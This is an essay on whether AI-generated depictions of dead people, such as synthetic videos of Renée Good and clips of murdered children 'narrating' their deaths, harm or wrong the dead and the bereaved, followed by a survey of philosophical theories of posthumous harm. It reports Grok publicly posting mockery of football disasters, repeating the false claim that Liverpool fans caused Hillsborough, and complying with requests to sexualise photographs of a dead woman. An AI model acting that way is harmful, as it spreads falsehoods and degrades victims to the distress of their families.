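# Can generative AI wrong the dead and the people who mourn them?

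## What have AI systems been made to show and say about people who died?

Since at least 2023, people have used generative AI, which can produce text, images, sound and video, to make new scenes of real people who have died. Some do it out of love. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined 53 services that preserve or imitate a dead person, mostly for those who knew them. Other makers are strangers who mock the dead, exploit the way they died, or portray them inaccurately. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing long before computers about whether anyone can wrong the dead, or only the people who mourn them, and the strangers' material adds new cases to that debate.

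On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renée Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. A week later Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *‘Digital desecrations’* that more than 20 synthetic videos of her had appeared on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. One shows her smiling in the driver's seat, then singing a 1990 rap song as she drives away. In another, her likeness jokes about her own shooting. A third shows her on the ground with an officer's knee on her neck, imitating the 2020 police killing of George Floyd in the same city. The count is a minimum because it covers only what Indicator, a two-person publication on online deception, could find by searching.

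Still images came sooner. AFP's *After Minneapolis shooting, AI fabrications of victim and shooter* (2026) reported that within hours of the shooting, X users were asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter an old photograph of Good so that she appeared in a bikini. They did the same with a photograph of her body and with pictures of another woman they had mistaken for her. Later that month, a TikTok video with 666,000 views showed an imitation news anchor announcing an invented affair between Good and the officer who killed her, according to Indicator's *YouTube CEO promises to tackle AI slop* (2026). A new picture of her was not in itself an insult, since protesters against ICE also made signs and art from the footage of her last moments, according to 404 Media's *How Right Wing Influencers Used AI Slop*.

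### Four other cases

In early March 2026 users of X, which Musk also owns, began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about football clubs, and Grok posted its replies in public. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes replies about the Munich air disaster of 1958, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players, and about Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward who died in July 2025. Others concerned Hillsborough, the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Although users had asked only for vulgarity, Grok also blamed the disaster on Liverpool's own fans. Police had made the same false claim in 1989. Families campaigned against it for decades, and in April 2016 new inquests reached a finding of unlawful killing. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that Grok's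 posts also covered the Heysel Stadium disaster.

AI videos have shown murdered children "narrating" their own deaths since at least 2023. That year, an animated version of James Bulger, who was two when two ten-year-old boys abducted him from a Merseyside shopping centre and killed him in 1993, described the abduction on TikTok, as the BBC reported in *James Bulger's mother criticises 'sick' AI clips of murdered son*. In 2025 the BBC found more such clips on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Its report *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* traces them to accounts that post about crime, apparently for clicks and money. Some of these accounts use the same format for every victim. Fox LA's *Social media accounts using AI videos of dead children* describes makers taking the children's photographs from news stories.

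Some of these videos invent events as well as the narrator. Asiah Kudi was 20 months old when she died in Brighton in December 2019, after her mother had left her alone for six days. A TikTok account posted what purported to be her call to the emergency services, though she was too young to speak, as Luck points out in *AI adds cruel twist to 'true crime' genre*. The clip drew over 700,000 views before TikTok removed it.

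OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing the results. It required consent from living public figures before they could appear, but exempted "historical figures". By mid-October, according to Dawn's *OpenAI halts Sora 2 from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), clips of Malcolm X, Elvis Presley and Amy Winehouse had spread across social media, along with versions of King's "I Have a Dream" speech that demeaned him. Many were merely silly. Nusca (2025), in *Sora videos of deceased celebrities spark backlash*, lists the rapper Tupac Shakur living on in Cuba, but also the naturalist Steve Irwin attacking the stingray that killed him.

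OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, according to its page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. By then, the network-analysis company Graphika had already seen members of two online subcultures that relied on Sora start using rival tools such as Kling AI and Google's Veo 3, as it reported in *Close to the Edge*. Videos of dead people kept appearing after the closure. In September 2026, a new one appeared to show the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, ranting about a conspiracy theory, according to Comic Sands' *Robin Williams' Daughter Rips Trolls For Posting AI Videos* (2026).

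No one has found any malice in the last case. On 22 August 2026 a car travelling the wrong way down a dual carriageway near Middlesbrough hit a police vehicle and killed two officers, Tom Clough and Matthew Blades. Tribute posts soon carried portraits that supposedly showed the pair, but Cleveland Police confirmed that the faces belonged to neither man. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that the graphic contained an invisible watermark indicating it came from OpenAI's tools.

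### How the cases differ

| Case | What the maker does with the death | Who the dead were | Time since death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos and images of Renée Good, January 2026 | Mocks it, sometimes sexualises her | Private person | Hours to weeks |
| Grok's football posts, March 2026 | Mocks it, with a falsehood about Hillsborough | Mostly private people; some famous players | Eight months (Jota) to 68 years (Munich) |
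| Narrating children, 2023 onwards | Exploits it for views, sometimes with invented events | Private people | About 30 years for James Bulger, far less for others |
| Sora 2 clips, October 2025 | Ranges from whimsy to mockery | Public figures | 14 years (Winehouse) to 60 (Malcolm X) |
| Police portraits, August 2026 | Misrepresents the men's faces, nothing more | Private people | Two days |

The possible objections depend on what the maker does with the death. Mockery expresses contempt for a particular person. Exploitation may not. The Bulger clips show him as an innocent child, and the objection is that their makers use him. Someone who admires a dead person may still depict them falsely. These categories can overlap. For example, the invented emergency call in Asiah Kudi's name was both a lie and a bid for views.

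Fame matters because public figures have always been open to satire, biography and fiction, and those uses have a value that a joke about a crash victim lacks. OpenAI and King's estate acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" even as they announced a halt to videos of him. But a killing can make a private person famous. Hardly anyone outside Renée Good's own circle had heard of her on 6 January. Two days later her face was widely known, and she had never had the chance to accept the scrutiny that comes with fame.

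The time since a death is only a rough guide to who is left to grieve. Malcolm X died in 1965, but his daughter Ilyasah Shabazz, who was two and saw the assassination, has objected to the Sora clips of him. The official falsehood about Hillsborough stood for more than two decades after the disaster, so repeating it in 2026 revived something the families had only recently got corrected.

### How a system makes such material

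None of this takes much skill. To produce text, the user types a request, and a language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict which words come next, composes the reply a fragment at a time. That writing contains slanders as well as their corrections. A request for abuse makes the slanders more likely to appear in the reply, and word prediction does not itself check them against the record. Preventing such replies requires further training that teaches the model to refuse, or a filter on requests and outputs.

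To make a picture or video, the user supplies one or more photographs of the person and a sentence describing the new scene. Most current models begin with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the photographs steer the image towards the right face, and the sentence steers it towards the right setting and action. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for systems that detect fakes, covers 16 techniques for fabricating or altering people. Four of them account for most of the cases above. Identity-preserving generation places a known face in a new image, and image-to-video generation animates a still photograph. Talking-head synthesis fits the face and lips to a soundtrack, and voice cloning makes new speech in a voice taken from a recorded sample.

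Until recently, a maker had to chain such techniques together, but newer products combine them. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance that accepts text, images, video and audio together as references and generates picture and sound jointly. Ordinary customers can use it in Adobe's Firefly software and, according to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance*, attach up to 12 reference files. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) presents a model that takes a speaker's voice from an everyday recording and fits the delivery and room echo to the place shown in the picture. A single phone video of someone talking, still on their social media page after they die, could supply both the face and the voice.

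When a user doesn't supply details about a person who died, the system makes up plausible ones. If someone asks for portraits of two named constables without attaching a photograph, it will probably produce convincing images of two strangers in uniform. It can also create a voice for a toddler who never spoke.

### What is new about it

The six scholars whom Mantzarlis interviewed readily pointed out that mockery of the dead is old. Political cartoonists, state propagandists and tabloid editors have all misused the dead. White Americans once mailed their relatives picture postcards of lynchings. From 1996 to 2012, the website Rotten.com hosted macabre pictures of the dead and dying. The communication professor Akiko Orita cited it as evidence that desecration needs no technical editing, because the framing of a genuine picture can be enough. Internet trolls were already harassing the families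 of murder victims before image generators existed. Tamara Kneese, who wrote a book on death and digital platforms, thinks generative AI may have extended the "ubiquity and reach" of the practice.

That makes the change one of degree, and the evidence for it is strong. Altered images of Good circulated within hours, and making them took a sentence and a photograph, while an earlier hoaxer needed an afternoon and some training. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that it is now "standard practice" for people online to add to breaking news stories, and that AI tools increasingly serve to "dehumanize victims".

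Julie Carpenter, who studies the ethics of emerging technology, also sees a difference in kind. She told Mantzarlis that AI impersonation moves from "depicting someone to ventriloquizing them". A cartoon of the dead woman is visibly the cartoonist's work, but a synthetic video has her perform the insult herself, with her own face and apparent feelings, and it borrows "the authority of the person's likeness". Shi and DiFranzo draw a similar line between stored remains and generated ones. A memorial page keeps what a person left behind, whereas a voice model can deliver words the person never recorded and an avatar can enter a scene the person never saw. One of their cases is a set of videos of the dead singer Qiao Renliang, which strangers made and his family opposed.

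Actors and impressionists have long put words into the mouths of the dead, but audiences know they are watching an actor, and a performance takes rehearsal, money and someone willing to put a name to it. The synthetic version removes those checks. Carpenter's point holds whether or not viewers are fooled. People often are, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, although combined video, audio and text seem easier to spot. But a video of a shooting victim singing about nothing as she drives away still affects viewers who know it is fake. Zelda Williams condemned the September video of her father although she called it robotic and unconvincing, as Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) reports.

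Grok's football posts were new because a company's own product composed the abuse on request and published it, whereas previously a person had to think of the words. Ventriloquism does not describe this case, since the posts gave no dead person a face or a voice.

### Harm, wrong and the people who might complain

The ethics of these cases depends on distinguishing harm from wrong, though ordinary speech uses the words almost interchangeably. To harm someone is to make their life go worse for them, as when a false rumour gets a teacher fired. To wrong someone is to violate a duty you owe them. A neighbour who secretly reads the teacher's diary wrongs her, even if it never affects her life. Harm can also occur without wrong, as when a better candidate fairly wins the post she wanted.

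A degrading fabrication is invented text, image, audio or video that shows a real person as contemptible, ridiculous or sexualised, or that makes light of how they died. The video in which Good's likeness jokes about her shooting is a clear example. The portraits of Clough and Blades are fabricated but not degrading. The videos narrated by avatars of children are harder to classify. The avatars invite pity, but the videos present the killing of a child as entertainment, which is one way of making light of a death.

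Three parties might have a complaint against whoever makes such material: the dead person, the bereaved, and a mourning community. The bereaved are relatives and close friends, such as James Bulger's mother, Denise Fergus, who has asked the British government for a new law. A mourning community is a larger group that shares the loss and keeps its memory, such as a town, a people, or, as at Hillsborough, the supporters of a football club. One party can have a complaint when another does not. If Renée Good had left no family or close friends, most people would still feel that the videos wronged her. Whether they are right depends on whether there is still anyone to be wronged.

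## Can a person be harmed after death?

The most familiar way to wrong people is to harm them, so whether a mocking video wrongs a dead person depends partly on whether it can harm them. Posthumous harm is harm to a person caused by something that happens after their death. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Heathwood (2025) reports the impression that most people, when asked, doubt that it exists. If the dead live on and can hear us, ridicule could hurt them much as it hurts anyone else, so philosophers who discuss the question assume, for argument's sake, that people stop existing when they die.

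An invented case helps to compare the answers. After reading a newspaper's leering coverage of a murdered woman, Marian told her husband that if she were ever murdered, she would want people to remember her with respect. She never changed her mind. Years later a stranger murders her. Three weeks after the funeral, someone she never met posts a synthetic video in which her likeness jokes about the killing. Her husband suffers when he sees it, but does the video harm Marian?

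### Three theories of well-being

Since harm makes a life go worse, the answer depends on what makes a life go well or badly. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three types.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and that friends, money and a good name are worth having for the pleasure they bring. On this view, nothing that happens after Marian's death can harm her, because she no longer feels anything. A version by the American philosopher Fred Feldman allows for such harm, because a pleasure's value depends partly on whether what the person takes pleasure in is true. If Marian enjoyed the thought that people would always speak well of her, the video makes that pleasure worth less.

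Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. A desire is satisfied, in their sense, when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person finds out or feels content. In Heathwood's example, a man wants to be cremated and his survivors bury him instead. On an unrestricted version of the theory, the burial is bad for him even though he is dead by then. The video frustrates Marian's wish in the same way.

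Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whatever they feel or want. Their lists often include knowledge as a good, and some might include false belief as a corresponding bad. Marian died believing that people would treat her memory decently, and the video makes that belief false. Dishonour may also belong on the list. Aristotle reported a common view that honours and dishonours could be good or bad for a dead man, just as they could be for a living man who does not know of them.

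Two of the three families of theories therefore leave room for posthumous harm, but philosophers have not agreed on which family is right. Heathwood doubts that they can settle that question first and then use the answer to decide whether the dead can be harmed. Mark Overvold, a desire theorist, found it so hard to see how events after death could affect anyone's interests that he revised his theory to count only desires for events that require the person to exist when they occur. Because beliefs about the dead are part of the evidence for a theory of well-being, the question depends largely on arguments that deal with the dead directly.

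### Harm that nobody feels

The main argument for posthumous harm begins with the living. In outline, following Heathwood, it runs:

1. An event can be bad for a person even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after a person's death can be bad for them too.
3. Therefore, events after a person's death can be bad for them.

Step 1 contradicts the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects their experience. The requirement has some appeal because it is hard to see how something could benefit people without affecting them. In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a counterexample. He imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while everyone who despises him is polite to his face. The man never finds out and never suffers for it. If the experience requirement is true, nothing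 bad has happened to him, yet most people think his life is going much worse than he supposes.

Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because the betrayal was already bad, as *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (Dees, 2019) explains. This answers a defender of the requirement who might say that betrayal is bad only because people usually discover it. A man who learned that his friends had betrayed him would wish that they had been loyal, and it would be odd if he wished only that they had hidden it a little longer.

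Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, makes the same point on a larger scale. A person floats in a tank while neuroscientists stimulate their brain, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people judge that a real life that felt exactly the same would be better for the person living it. Later survey experiments seemed to weaken this judgement, but the American philosopher David Boonin, who defends posthumous harm in his book *Dead Wrong*, found a flaw in them. According to *David Boonin*, Timmerman's (2022) review of the book, the surveys told people that they would lose their memories on leaving the machine, which gave them a separate reason to stay.

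Jeff McMahan (1988) gave a thought experiment for step 2, which Frugé (2022) discusses in *Value after death*. A man is on holiday on a remote island when, on Friday, his life's work collapses at home. The news will not reach the island until Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. McMahan found it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would be any different if the collapse had come just after his death. The same test applies to Marian. Suppose that the attack leaves her unconscious for a day before she dies. If someone posts the video an hour before her death, it is as cruel to her as ridicule is to Nagel's man, and she will never know. It seems strange that posting it two hours later would make it harmless.

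Unlike Marian, though, a living man could find out about his false friends. Some philosophers think the betrayal harms him because he could discover it. John Martin Fischer replied with cases in which the victim could not possibly find out, and Dees agrees that the betrayal still seems to make the victim's life worse.

### The missing subject

Someone can accept that the living can be harmed without feeling it and still doubt step 2, for a reason that goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Around 300 BCE, he argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens after death. Nagel's man exists while his friends laugh at him, but Marian no longer exists when the video appears. The problem of the missing subject is that it is hard to see how someone who doesn't exist could be harmed.

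The argument rests on an existence requirement, under which an event can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if that person exists at that time. The act that causes the harm can still come before the victim exists. If a company dumps toxic waste beside a house, it can harm a child who is born there two years later, because the child exists when the harm itself, the illness, occurs.

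A philosopher can reject the experience requirement because of Nagel's man and still accept the existence requirement because of Epicurus's argument. Defenders of posthumous harm therefore have to explain when the harm occurs and who is harmed, and they have given four main answers.

#### The harm falls on the person while alive

George Pitcher wrote in 1984 that "the dead, if they exist at all, are so much dust," a line Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*. Pitcher argued that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who was once alive. "Marian" can mean the remains in the cemetery, which nobody can harm, or the woman who lived for several decades, whom philosophers call the antemortem person. That woman held the wish that the video thwarts. Hauskeller (2017) illustrates Pitcher's idea with an author who spends a lifetime on a masterpiece that is destroyed soon after the author's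 death, before anyone has read it. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, took the same view in 1984 and held that the harm begins when the person acquires the interest that later events will defeat. On this view, Marian's harm would date from the day she first cared how people would remember her.

Posthumous harm looks like backward causation, as if a video posted this spring could affect a woman in an earlier year, when she was alive. Defenders answer with the example of a last cigarette. Mia finishes a cigarette and announces that she will never smoke again. Five years later she lights another. The new cigarette has no physical effect on the old one, but because of it, the old one was not her last. That was true from the beginning, although nobody could have known it. *Dead Wrong* (Boonin 2019) uses a baseball example, in which what a man called Chris wanted to be true in January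 turned out false because the Red Sox beat the Dodgers in the October 2018 World Series. Whether any wish about the future comes true depends on later events in the same way, without those events causing anything in the past.

Joan Callahan, a critic of posthumous harm, raised another difficulty in 1987. If the harm occurs during the victim's life, the culprit seems to be to blame before doing anything. The person who made the video would have been guilty years earlier, before he had heard of Marian. Raymond Belliotti replied that we can date blame from the act even if we date the harm earlier, and Heathwood accepts this. Heathwood also rejects the charge of backward causation. The remaining difficulty is that it is odd to tell a contented woman that she is being harmed at that moment.

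#### The harm falls after death on something that survives

In the 1970s Feinberg had instead held that people's interests can outlive them and are the true subjects of harm. On that view, Marian's interest in her good name would survive her, and the video would damage that interest. Feinberg later gave up the idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". In 2008 Daniel Sperling proposed a "Human Subject" that always exists in a non-material way, and Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects, somewhat like numbers. It is hard to see how Marian could become such a thing or, if she doesn't, why she should mind what happens to it. It is also unclear how something without a mind could fare well or badly.

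Dees proposes a less exotic candidate, Marian's life as a whole. A person's life is the subject of their biography, and in Dees's view it goes on existing after they die, as a sculpture outlasts its sculptor. In 1972 a man damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, more than four centuries after the artist's death. Dees concedes that no posthumous event can lower a person's well-being, meaning the moment-to-moment quality of their experience, but argues that such an event can still mar their life. This fits the idea that mockery spoils something Marian made. But the video changes what people think or feel about her life without altering anything she did, whereas the hammer broke the marble itself. Belliotti also thinks that a life story outlasts its owner, but concludes that damage to the story is not strictly harm to the person.

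#### The harm falls after death on nobody who still exists

Harriet Baber, and Frugé in later work, reject the existence requirement. Frugé proposes that something can be good or bad for a person as long as they were alive at some earlier time, and supports this by extending McMahan's island story. Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is away scuba diving while a lifetime's work collapses at home in stages from Friday to Monday. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, who knew nothing of the losses. It seems arbitrary to say that the harm stopped on Sunday, or that Monday's losses, unlike the others, harmed Aggie at some earlier time. Similarly, if someone released the mocking video in daily instalments, beginning while Marian lay unconscious and ending after she died, it would be natural to say that each clip harmed her on the day it appeared.

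A follower of Pitcher can reply that if every frustrated desire harms a person at the time they hold it, Friday's losses and Monday's are treated alike, with nothing arbitrary left. Dating the harm to the event that frustrates the desire also has strange results for the living. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, who takes up baseball, learns that the Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wishes they had won. They lost, so she would have been harmed in 2018, before she cared about the team.

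Frugé tries to explain how well-being could go on without anyone to have it. A composer might write a rule that turns five centuries of city temperatures into notes and then die immediately, and the piece would keep growing. Well-being may be a similar artefact, which people create by caring about things and which can outlast them. Frugé admits that the analogy is only suggestive. The two also differ, because other people can play and hear the music, whereas Marian's well-being is supposed to matter to Marian.

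#### The harm has no date

Nagel suggested that although a person has a definite place in time, the good and bad things that befall them may not. The video would then be bad for Marian, but not at any particular time. This avoids the existence requirement, which applies only to harms that happen at a time. But headaches are bad for people when they have them, and ridicule seems bad for the living while it is happening. The claim that only posthumous harms lack a date looks invented to save the theory, and Heathwood calls it "dubiously ad hoc".

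### Wishes and how they lapse

Pitcher's answer does best on these tests, and it works most naturally with desires, because a particular person holds a desire at a particular time. Together they form the desire-frustration account, which Heathwood calls the standard account of posthumous harm. On this account, an event harms a dead person when, and because, it happens after their death and frustrates a desire they had.

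As stated, the account covers too much. Some desires seem too foolish or wicked for it to matter whether they are fulfilled, such as wanting to set fire to a cat for fun, and others seem too remote from the person's life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger once, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers years later, unknown to Parfit, that hardly makes Parfit's life go better. Boonin therefore requires that what the person wanted be relevant to their own life. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* quotes Pitcher's rough definition, which is limited to "important" desires or interests. Marian's wish passes all these tests because it was decent, it concerned how people would think of her, and she cared enough about it to tell her husband.

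The hardest objection comes from a story that Richard Brandt told in 1979, though he wasn't discussing the dead. Brandt's six-year-old son has decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Nobody planning for the boy's lifelong good would give that wish any weight, and adults likewise ignore things they used to want. If lapsed desires don't count, then no desire about what happens after death can count, because the person no longer wants anything by then, as is true of Marian when the video appears.

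One response is to accept the principle and count a desire only if the person still has it at the relevant time, which rules out posthumous harm. Defenders of posthumous harm instead distinguish between kinds of desire. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening usually means to go only if they still feel like it. The boy's wish is probably like that, so it expires when he outgrows it. Marian's cannot be, because it concerned a time when she knew she would be dead. But suppose the boy had insisted, at six, on a ride at fifty even if he no longer wanted one. His wish would then have the same form as hers, yet missing the ride still doesn't seem bad for him.

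Another proposal is that old desires lose their force when people change their minds, which Marian never did. Heathwood tests this by having the boy lose his wish through a blow to the head. The boy hasn't changed his mind either, yet his family could still ignore the old wish when he is fifty. But at fifty he has other wishes and would have to take the ride himself, so his present view has a better claim than the child's. Marian has no later self who could overrule what she told her husband. This difference helps the proposal, though it doesn't show why a wish that nobody overrules should go on counting.

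Another reply compares past harm to past pain. Parfit imagined waking in hospital, unsure whether he had had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or would have one hour of it tomorrow. Doctors would erase the memory in either case. Most people would hope it was the ten hours, since that suffering would be over. Perhaps missing the roller-coaster does harm the boy, but only in the past, when he had the wish, so his family can disregard it. But Marian's harm is also in the past, so by the same reasoning the video's maker could disregard it. Heathwood suggests that other people may have reason to care about harms that the victim could sensibly disregard, or that unfelt harms, unlike pain, may still matter once they are past. Accepting either suggestion may mean admitting that the boy's old wish deserves some weight.

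### How much a posthumous event can matter

Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, compares two cases on which people's intuitions diverge. In the first, Priam, king of Troy, is imagined to die happy while the Greek fleet is still at sea. The Greeks then destroy his city and kill his children. It seems wrong to say that all was well with him because he died in time. In the second, an invented painter, Vin Gough, longs for recognition but sells almost nothing and dies poor and miserable, believing himself a failure. Years later critics hail him as a genius. On Pitcher's view the painter was succeeding all along, but it is hard to believe that this did him any good.

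Scarre's explanation is that several things contribute to a good life and their importance varies from person to person. Priam cared above all about what he was building, whereas the painter's story draws attention to his misery. The judgements would change if the two men had cared about different things. A selfish Priam who wanted only a comfortable old age would lose nothing when Troy fell after his death, and a confident painter who worked for posterity would gain from his later fame.

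That helps us judge how badly the video harms Marian. Her life was mostly happy, and the video can't make it any less so. It defeats one of her wishes, so the size of the harm depends on how much that wish mattered in her life. The effect of time also depends on what the person cared about. Scarre doubts that the fall of Troy would have been as bad for Priam if it had happened a century later, since he would have cared less about it, but a poet might care more about readers in two thousand years than in two hundred. Marian was probably thinking of the years when people who knew her would still be alive.

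### The sceptics' case and Boonin's answer

Callahan and James Stacey Taylor, who argued against the possibility of posthumous harm in a 2012 book, both accept the experience requirement. In the strongest version of their case, two women live lives that match in every detail, down to the last thought. After both have died, someone makes a video mocking only one of them. Sceptics argue that there is no day on which the mocked woman's life went worse. Walter Glannon, another critic, holds that harm means a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind, and the mocked woman underwent no such change.

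Taylor also responds to the last cigarette example. *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (Olick, 2013), a review of Taylor's book, reports that he accepts that evidence found after a man's death can make it right to describe him as a murderer. But Taylor holds that being worse off is a different kind of property from being a murderer, because something has to cause it. Heathwood replies that if a frustrated desire is enough for harm, then whatever makes the desire a frustrated one is also enough, and no further cause is needed. So the disagreement over time and causes depends on whether the mere failure of a desire can make someone worse off.

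Sceptics can still object to the video. According to Dees, Callahan and Taylor both explain respect for wills by the interests of the living. People want to provide for their families after they die, so they maintain practices that carry out the wishes of the dead, and everyone benefits from being able to rely on them. Taylor also separates harm *to* people, which lowers their well-being, from harm *for* them, which thwarts something they cared about. The video would be harm for Marian but not harm to her. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two. Dees objects that the appeal to practices fails where nobody had any expectations to protect. Hardly anyone who died before 2023 expected to be imitated by a machine, though many must have expected the dead to be treated with ordinary decency.

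Taylor's full position has another drawback. In *Death, posthumous harm, and bioethics* (2014), a summary of the book, Taylor calls the position "full-blooded epicureanism" and includes in it the claim that death does not harm the person who dies. If that is right, the murderer did not harm Marian by ending her life either, whatever pain or fear the attack caused. Most people will find that harder to believe than posthumous harm. A sceptic about posthumous harm can reject that claim, though. Death may be bad for Marian because it deprived her of the good years she would otherwise have had, but it doesn't follow that anything after her death can be bad for her.

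Boonin starts with a couple, Bob and Carol, who have promised to be faithful. Carol has an affair that Bob never discovers and that never affects his experience. Boonin compares Bob with Rob, whose life is identical except that his partner is faithful, and expects most readers to think Rob's life goes better. After rejecting other explanations, such as Bob's false beliefs, Boonin concludes that Carol harms Bob because he wants her to be faithful and she isn't. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and others can frustrate those too. The painter Clyfford Still, whose case opens the book, wanted a single museum to hold all his work and got his wish about thirty years after his death.

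Boonin answers critics who insist on a physical cause by arguing that Carol's affair harms Bob the instant it happens, however far away he is. No physical cause can cross a distance instantly, any more than it can run backwards in time, so a critic who accepts that Carol harms Bob has already accepted harm without a physical cause. Timmerman finds no fault with the comparison but thinks it may count against the desire theory itself, since a reader could decide that Carol never harmed Bob. Timmerman expects Boonin's argument to persuade mainly people who already lean towards that theory.

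Chan (2023), in another review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, thinks the argument applies more widely. If honest relationships belong on an objective list of what is good for people, Carol harms Bob whatever he wants, and the same reasoning applies to the dead. The argument does show that someone who thinks secret ridicule harms Nagel's man cannot easily deny that the video harms Marian. But those who think the ridicule does him no harm are unlikely to change their minds about her.

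### Victims who never formed a wish

Marian is a convenient example because she told her husband what she wanted. Few people ever state such a wish, but a desire can exist without being spoken or even in mind, as Aggie's hopes for the farm business did during the scuba diving. Many adults hate the thought of being laughed at in public, and few of them would limit that feeling to their own lifetime. It is reasonable to credit most adult victims with some standing wish of this kind, although relatives may have to guess how far it went. On the desire-frustration account, a mocking video would not harm someone who had sincerely said that people could mock them as much as they liked after their death.

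The account fails altogether for the youngest victims. James Bulger was two and Asiah Kudi was 20 months old, too young to have had any wish about how strangers would remember them. They would no doubt have minded if they had grown up, but the account depends on desires that someone actually had.

Objective-list theorists can include these children, because they can say that ridicule is bad for people whether or not they care about it. But this makes the problem of the missing subject worse, because James Bulger had no wish that could date his harm, as Marian's wish dates hers. If the harm comes after his death, it breaks the existence requirement, and if it has no date, the charge of special pleading returns. Peter Railton raised a more general worry in 1986, that a person's good must have some connection with what they would find compelling, at least if they were rational and aware. The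 children might meet that condition, since an informed adult would find the mockery hateful, but this again appeals to an adult who never lived.

The best-developed theory of posthumous harm therefore applies most clearly to a woman who once mentioned to her husband how she hoped people would remember her, and least clearly to a murdered toddler. Most people would object at least as strongly on the child's behalf. They may still be right, if it is possible to wrong someone without making their life go worse.

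## Is it wrong in itself to degrade or lie about the dead?

Frustrated wishes cannot explain why it would be wrong to mock a murdered toddler, who had no wishes about how she would be treated after death. Some philosophers reply that certain kinds of treatment are bad for people whatever they want. Others argue, without appealing to harm, that the living can owe things to the dead even if nobody can make a dead person's life go worse.

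### From a coma to a corpse

Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, argues that people can be harmed after death, without relying on their wishes. On her view, being degraded is bad for people in itself. Her main example, which Heathwood summarises, is a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. The woman feels nothing and, we can suppose, never finds out. Most people would still say that something terrible happened to her, without first asking whether she had ever thought about the possibility.

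According to a review of *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, the essay collection that contains Levenbook's chapter, she extends this case to the dead by comparing a patient who will wake up with one who never will. She finds the abuse equally degrading to both. Because she counts the patient who will never wake as dead, she concludes that an event after death can lower a person's welfare. The reviewer doesn't accept that a permanent coma is death. But Levenbook also argues directly from the sexual abuse of a corpse, which seems to degrade somebody. On her view, it degrades the person whose body it was.

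Heathwood thinks Railton's worry about goods and bads that have no connection with a person's concerns arguably counts against accounts like this one. The worry has little force in the case of the comatose woman, who would be horrified to learn what had happened. It has more force in the case of a comedian who asks his friends to stage the most insulting funeral they can devise, because he would have laughed at the insults that are supposed to make it bad for him. Levenbook could answer that insults he invited do not degrade him. A small child is a harder case for her, because he has no settled concerns for the bad to connect with.

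Levenbook argues in *Welfare and Harm After Death* that events after death can lower a person's welfare, but she concedes that her case is incomplete. Many philosophers think that harm requires more than lowered welfare.

### From a corpse to an image

A synthetic video doesn't touch the corpse or contain any part of the dead person, so someone could accept all of Levenbook's claims about bodies and still deny that they apply to pictures.

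But a stranger can degrade a living woman without touching her, by putting her face into a pornographic video. The American Scholar's *Welcome to the Bioemporium* describes degradation as being reduced in rank, as when patients feel that doctors are treating them as medical curiosities, and counts the desecration of a grave as an example. If that is right, a picture can degrade someone as surely as physical contact can. Renée Good's case comes close to involving both, because users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph of her dead body as well as one taken while she was alive. Anyone who thinks that undressing her corpse would degrade her needs a reason to think that digitally undressing it in a photograph is harmless.

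Degrading a synthetic image of a dead person is probably a lesser offence than degrading their corpse. A corpse is the remains of one particular person whatever anyone believes, but a synthetic image shows a particular person only because its maker used that person's face or name. Reasoning about corpses therefore applies to images only if the maker means to depict a real person or viewers recognise one. When users mistook another woman for Good, they attached Good's name to the other woman's face and demeaned both.

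The idea also needs a limit, or every unkind cartoon of a dead politician would count as degradation. A cartoonist who attacks a minister's record still treats him as answerable for what he did, but someone who makes a clip of a shooting victim joking about her own killing isn't holding her to account for anything.

### Wrong without harm

According to a review of Levenbook's chapter, Levenbook has found a wrong and mistaken it for a harm. Doctors who treat a patient without her consent may benefit her and still wrong her, because people can fail to respect someone without leaving her worse off. The review explains the abuse of the comatose woman in the same way. After her death, the abuser fails to respect the woman who used to exist. Posthumous harm is so puzzling because harm seems to require a cause that affects its victim, a requirement that doesn't apply to wronging someone.

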